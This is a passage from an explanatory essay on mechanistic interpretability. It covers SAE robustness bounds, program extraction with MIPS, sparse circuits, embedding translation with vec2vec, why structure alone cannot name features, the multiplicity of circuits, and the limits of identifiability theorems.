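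In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify the more modest claim that an SAE or transcoder stays close to the model it stands in for when someone rewords the input. For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, they proved that typically no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than 1. The gap grows in later layers. Special training reduced the proven bound at layer 6 by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Their verifier handles one layer at a time because it can't yet follow a set of inputs through the entire model.

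Calculating the bound takes only arithmetic, but Ladner and Althoff took the rewordings from a dictionary of synonyms. An operator working with code numbers would need someone to supply the synonyms. Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time, so a change in the features may correctly reflect a change in the model.

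### Extracting a program, or training a simpler network

In 2024, Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues presented MIPS, a method for turning a trained neural network into code. They trained small recurrent networks, which read an input one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. MIPS simplifies the network, looks for hidden states that fall on a regular grid, and replaces them with whole numbers. It then searches for formulas that reproduce the table of transitions between states.

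Suppose a network adds two binary numbers digit by digit, and its hidden state is always close to either −0.7 or 1.4. MIPS could call these states 0 and 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the current digits and $s$ is the state, the table would show that

$$\text{output} = (a + b + s) \bmod 2, \qquad s_{new} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a + b + s \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A person who knows arithmetic recognizes $s$ as the carry. The program runs just as well without that name, and anyone can test it on new sums.

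MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. It did not learn from human-written code, although people chose the tasks and supplied the training examples. The method works because the hidden states of the networks it analyzes take a few discrete values. Activations in a language model generally don't, and nobody has a short table of transitions for ordinary prose. Extending MIPS to language models would therefore take more than computing power.

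In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead, by training transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the task error below a fixed limit, replacing each removed part's activation with its average value. They called the remaining parts a circuit and measured interpretability by how few connections it had. At equal prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones.

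In one task, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron is active on both marks, and another is positive for one and negative for the other. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. An operator could describe this mechanism completely using the codes 12 and 55 in place of the two marks. They wouldn't know that the codes stand for punctuation, and they would have needed someone to suggest the task.

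A small circuit is easier to read, but its size doesn't measure how much of it anyone understands. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also linked a sparse model to an existing dense one, but described those results as preliminary.

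### Translating without a dictionary

If unnamed parts have such rich structure, perhaps their names could be worked out from it. The most encouraging evidence comes from text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Two such models give the same text unrelated coordinates. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's without any text that both models have embedded.

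Let $F$ translate from space A to space B and $G$ translate back. Training pushes them toward three conditions:

- A separate network can't distinguish $F(a)$ from real vectors in B.
- Translating there and back changes little, so $G(F(a)) \approx a$.
- Similar vectors stay similar, so $F(a_i) \cdot F(a_j) \approx a_i \cdot a_j$.

Any rotation meets the last two conditions if $G$ reverses it, so the condition on real vectors has to exclude the wrong rotations. It can do this only because the cloud of vectors is lopsided. If it were a perfect sphere, every rotation would fit equally well.

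Real clouds of vectors are lopsided enough to be matched by their shape. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones, and vec2vec correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors. Jha and colleagues also inferred the topics of documents and recovered some of the content of emails from translated vectors.

The training passes the token-renaming test because it uses only vectors, but reading the result fails it because someone has to know what the vectors in one space stand for. The researchers knew this for model B because they could run it on any text. If the contents of both spaces were unknown, vec2vec could still match vector 17 in one to vector 4,302 in the other, but the operator wouldn't know what either vector stood for.

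A substitution cipher, which replaces every letter with a fixed symbol, works the same way. A codebreaker who knows English guesses that the most common symbol is E and tries "the" for a frequent group of three. Someone who knows no language can compile the same counts and may learn, for example, that symbol 9 usually follows symbol 4. But they can't turn the counts into letters without a table of English letter frequencies to compare them with.

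Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, is a historical example. Alice Kober and Michael Ventris worked out which signs were related by studying how word endings varied, without knowing the sounds or the language. The grid they built was essential, but Ventris assigned sounds to the signs by guessing that certain words were the names of Cretan towns. He then recognized the language as Greek.

### Two features that can trade places

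A small graph shows why structure alone can't supply the missing step. Suppose a model has four features, which we happen to know stand for "compass direction", "north", "south" and "say a place name". The first sends 1.0 to each of the next two, and each of those sends 0.5 to the last. With sources as rows and targets as columns, the connections are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

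Let $P$ be the permutation that exchanges features 2 and 3. Exchanging both their rows and their columns leaves the table as it was:

$$P\,W P^\top = W$$

Suppose a rule $N$ assigns names using only the connections. Renumbering the features must not change which feature gets which name, so $N$ must satisfy $N(PWP^\top) = P\,N(W)$. Since $PWP^\top = W$, we get $N(W) = P\,N(W)$, so any such rule gives features 2 and 3 the same name and cannot call one "north" and the other "south".

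More structure doesn't necessarily help us recover the names. We could add a feature for "Arctic" after "north" and one for "Antarctic" after "south". If the new connections have equal weights, we can swap "north" with "south" and "Arctic" with "Antarctic" at the same time, and the table again stays the same.

In a real model, the weights would rarely be exactly equal. Suppose "south" sends 0.4 to the last feature instead of 0.5. Swapping any features now changes the table, so every feature has a unique position. If someone has already labeled another model with the same connections, the two graphs match in only one way, and the labels carry over. Vec2vec does something similar with sets of vectors.

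Without the labeled twin, the operator knows only that one feature sends 0.5 and the other 0.4. That difference tells the features apart, but someone still has to know which one stands for north. A model trained mostly on text from Australia might have the weights the other way round, and the table would look exactly the same.

Mathematical guarantees for SAEs don't provide names for features either. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), training can at best recover the true features up to their order and scale. Even a dictionary that did this perfectly would identify its features only by number.

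### Several circuits for one behavior

To carry labels over from a twin, researchers also need matching graphs from the two models. It is doubtful that they would get them, because even one model can have many circuits for the same behavior.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible subnetwork and found 85 that gave the right answer on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. Each subnetwork had 536 valid readings on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

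These counts leave out one ambiguity. To avoid counting trivial variants, Méloux and colleagues fixed by convention which of a neuron's values count as 1. Nothing in the network determines this choice, yet even the name of a logic gate depends on it. For example, a neuron that is high only when both its inputs are high is an AND gate if "high" means 1. If "high" means 0, the same neuron is an OR gate, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

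The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, which might be a reason for optimism about language models, since they do many things. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits.

So many circuits qualified partly because the standard was lenient. A circuit only had to give the right answers after everything else was removed, whether or not the full network depended on it. Many of the 85 circuits would fail the completeness test used for verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues expect stricter criteria to help, but they doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would, because it seems arbitrary to dismiss a completely different explanation for having one extra node.

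Language models can also have very different circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". It reports two circuits that perform this task with perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their parts.

In an example from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" without a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, followed up with similar questions for three smaller models, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" This usually made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar", while replacing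 the values of random neurons never did.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Four neurons were enough to change the Lion King answer in Qwen3-1.7B. For many questions, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons change the answer | Of these, questions with two separate groups that do |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
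| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate groups appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the model's margin for its answer was below a cutoff, and in 4 of 13 cases above it. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. When the margin is small, many different small interventions will change the answer, so some of the separate groups reflect the test more than the mechanism.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how zeroing a group of neurons can suggest the wrong label for them. Zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question, so calling them "capital" neurons would be misleading. An operator who had only code numbers for the neurons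 could run this check, given the questions.

The size of the parts also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were similar across inputs but also across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but varied across inputs. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind causal claims. The usually unstated assumptions it lists include that the parts under study account for every causal route to the behavior, and that an SAE recovers the model's own features and not "an arbitrary rotation".

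Williams and colleagues argue that science often needs several accounts of one thing, as when biologists study an animal's organs and its cells. That is a good answer when the accounts serve different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed, and the explanations still conflicted. An explanation that predicts and controls the model is good enough for many engineering purposes, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model *has* a certain mechanism needs more.

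### When the mapping does the work

Some researchers start with an algorithm that a network might use and look for it in the network. For example, to test whether a network uses a carry digit when it adds, they look for a mapping from its activations to the carry values 0 and 1. They then replace the part of the activations that represents the carry with the same part from a different sum, and check whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm.

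Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, this test can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. As a simplified example, suppose a layer still contains both numbers in full and has computed nothing. A sufficiently powerful mapping can compute the carry from those numbers, so the test would find a carry that the layer never computed.

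They showed this in practice by mapping randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task with 100% accuracy, even though those models can't do the task. This resembles the finding that labels can score well on SAE features from untrained networks, but this method doesn't use a language model to interpret anything, so the fault can't come from human concepts.

Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, makes the test informative again. But this restriction has to come from outside the test, and it assumes that the model stores information in a simple form, which nobody has shown is always true.

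### A structure that is unique under conditions

In August 2026, Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, claimed what they believe is the first theorem that guarantees a unique result for a basic object of mechanistic interpretability. They treat the layers of a model as steps in time. Let $\Psi(x)$ be a list of $N$ quantities computed from an activation $x$, and let $u$ be what attention adds at that layer. They look for matrices $A$ and $B$ that predict the same quantities one layer later:

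$$\Psi(x_{l+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_l) + B\,u_l$$

Another researcher might choose different combinations of the same quantities, such as sums and differences, and would get a different matrix. For example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad A' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

if we replace two quantities with their sum and difference. Both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks certain special directions, so these directions fade from layer to layer. Dhor and Chen prove that one can recover the eigenvalues from $M$ samples, in no particular order, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$.

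The proof requires a strong condition: the chosen quantities must be closed under the layer, meaning that each one, measured one layer later, is on average a linear combination of the same quantities before. The eigenvalues therefore depend on both the model and the chosen quantities. Another closed set with a different linear span can have different eigenvalues, and the theorem gives no basis for preferring either set. The abstract calls the eigenvalues an intrinsic property of the model, which is more than the theorem shows.

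Real dictionaries meet the condition only approximately, and Dhor and Chen acknowledge that more data doesn't remove the resulting error. They also found that a different, equally defensible treatment of attention changed the eigenvalues by five to nine times the sampling noise. When they compared copies of one small model that differed only in random starting weights, their test classified all nine pairs as distinct. The eigenvalues did become more consistent with more samples in all three main models, and in Qwen3-8B the largest error shrank at the predicted rate.

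Individual directions are much harder to recover than eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their directions fits equally well, which is another form of the compass problem. For GPT-2 small, Dhor and Chen estimate that the guarantee for eigenvalues needs about 10 million samples and the guarantee for directions needs about $6 \times 10^{16}$. When they used separate samples of data to pick the 16 directions that mattered most for the Mary-and-John task, the selections had an overlap of only 0.29.

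They conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". The theorem behind this conclusion compares the recovered directions with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Principal components aren't the same as human-readable concepts, so the theorem doesn't rule out that some of the recovered directions are readable. The comparison also depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike the eigenvalues.

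An experiment on SAEs supports the conclusion better. Dhor and Chen added a training penalty that pushes an SAE's features toward the closure condition. The difference between eigenvalues from separate halves of the data fell by 41%. But the average similarity between features from different training runs also fell, from 0.53 to 0.43, and the features are what people label.
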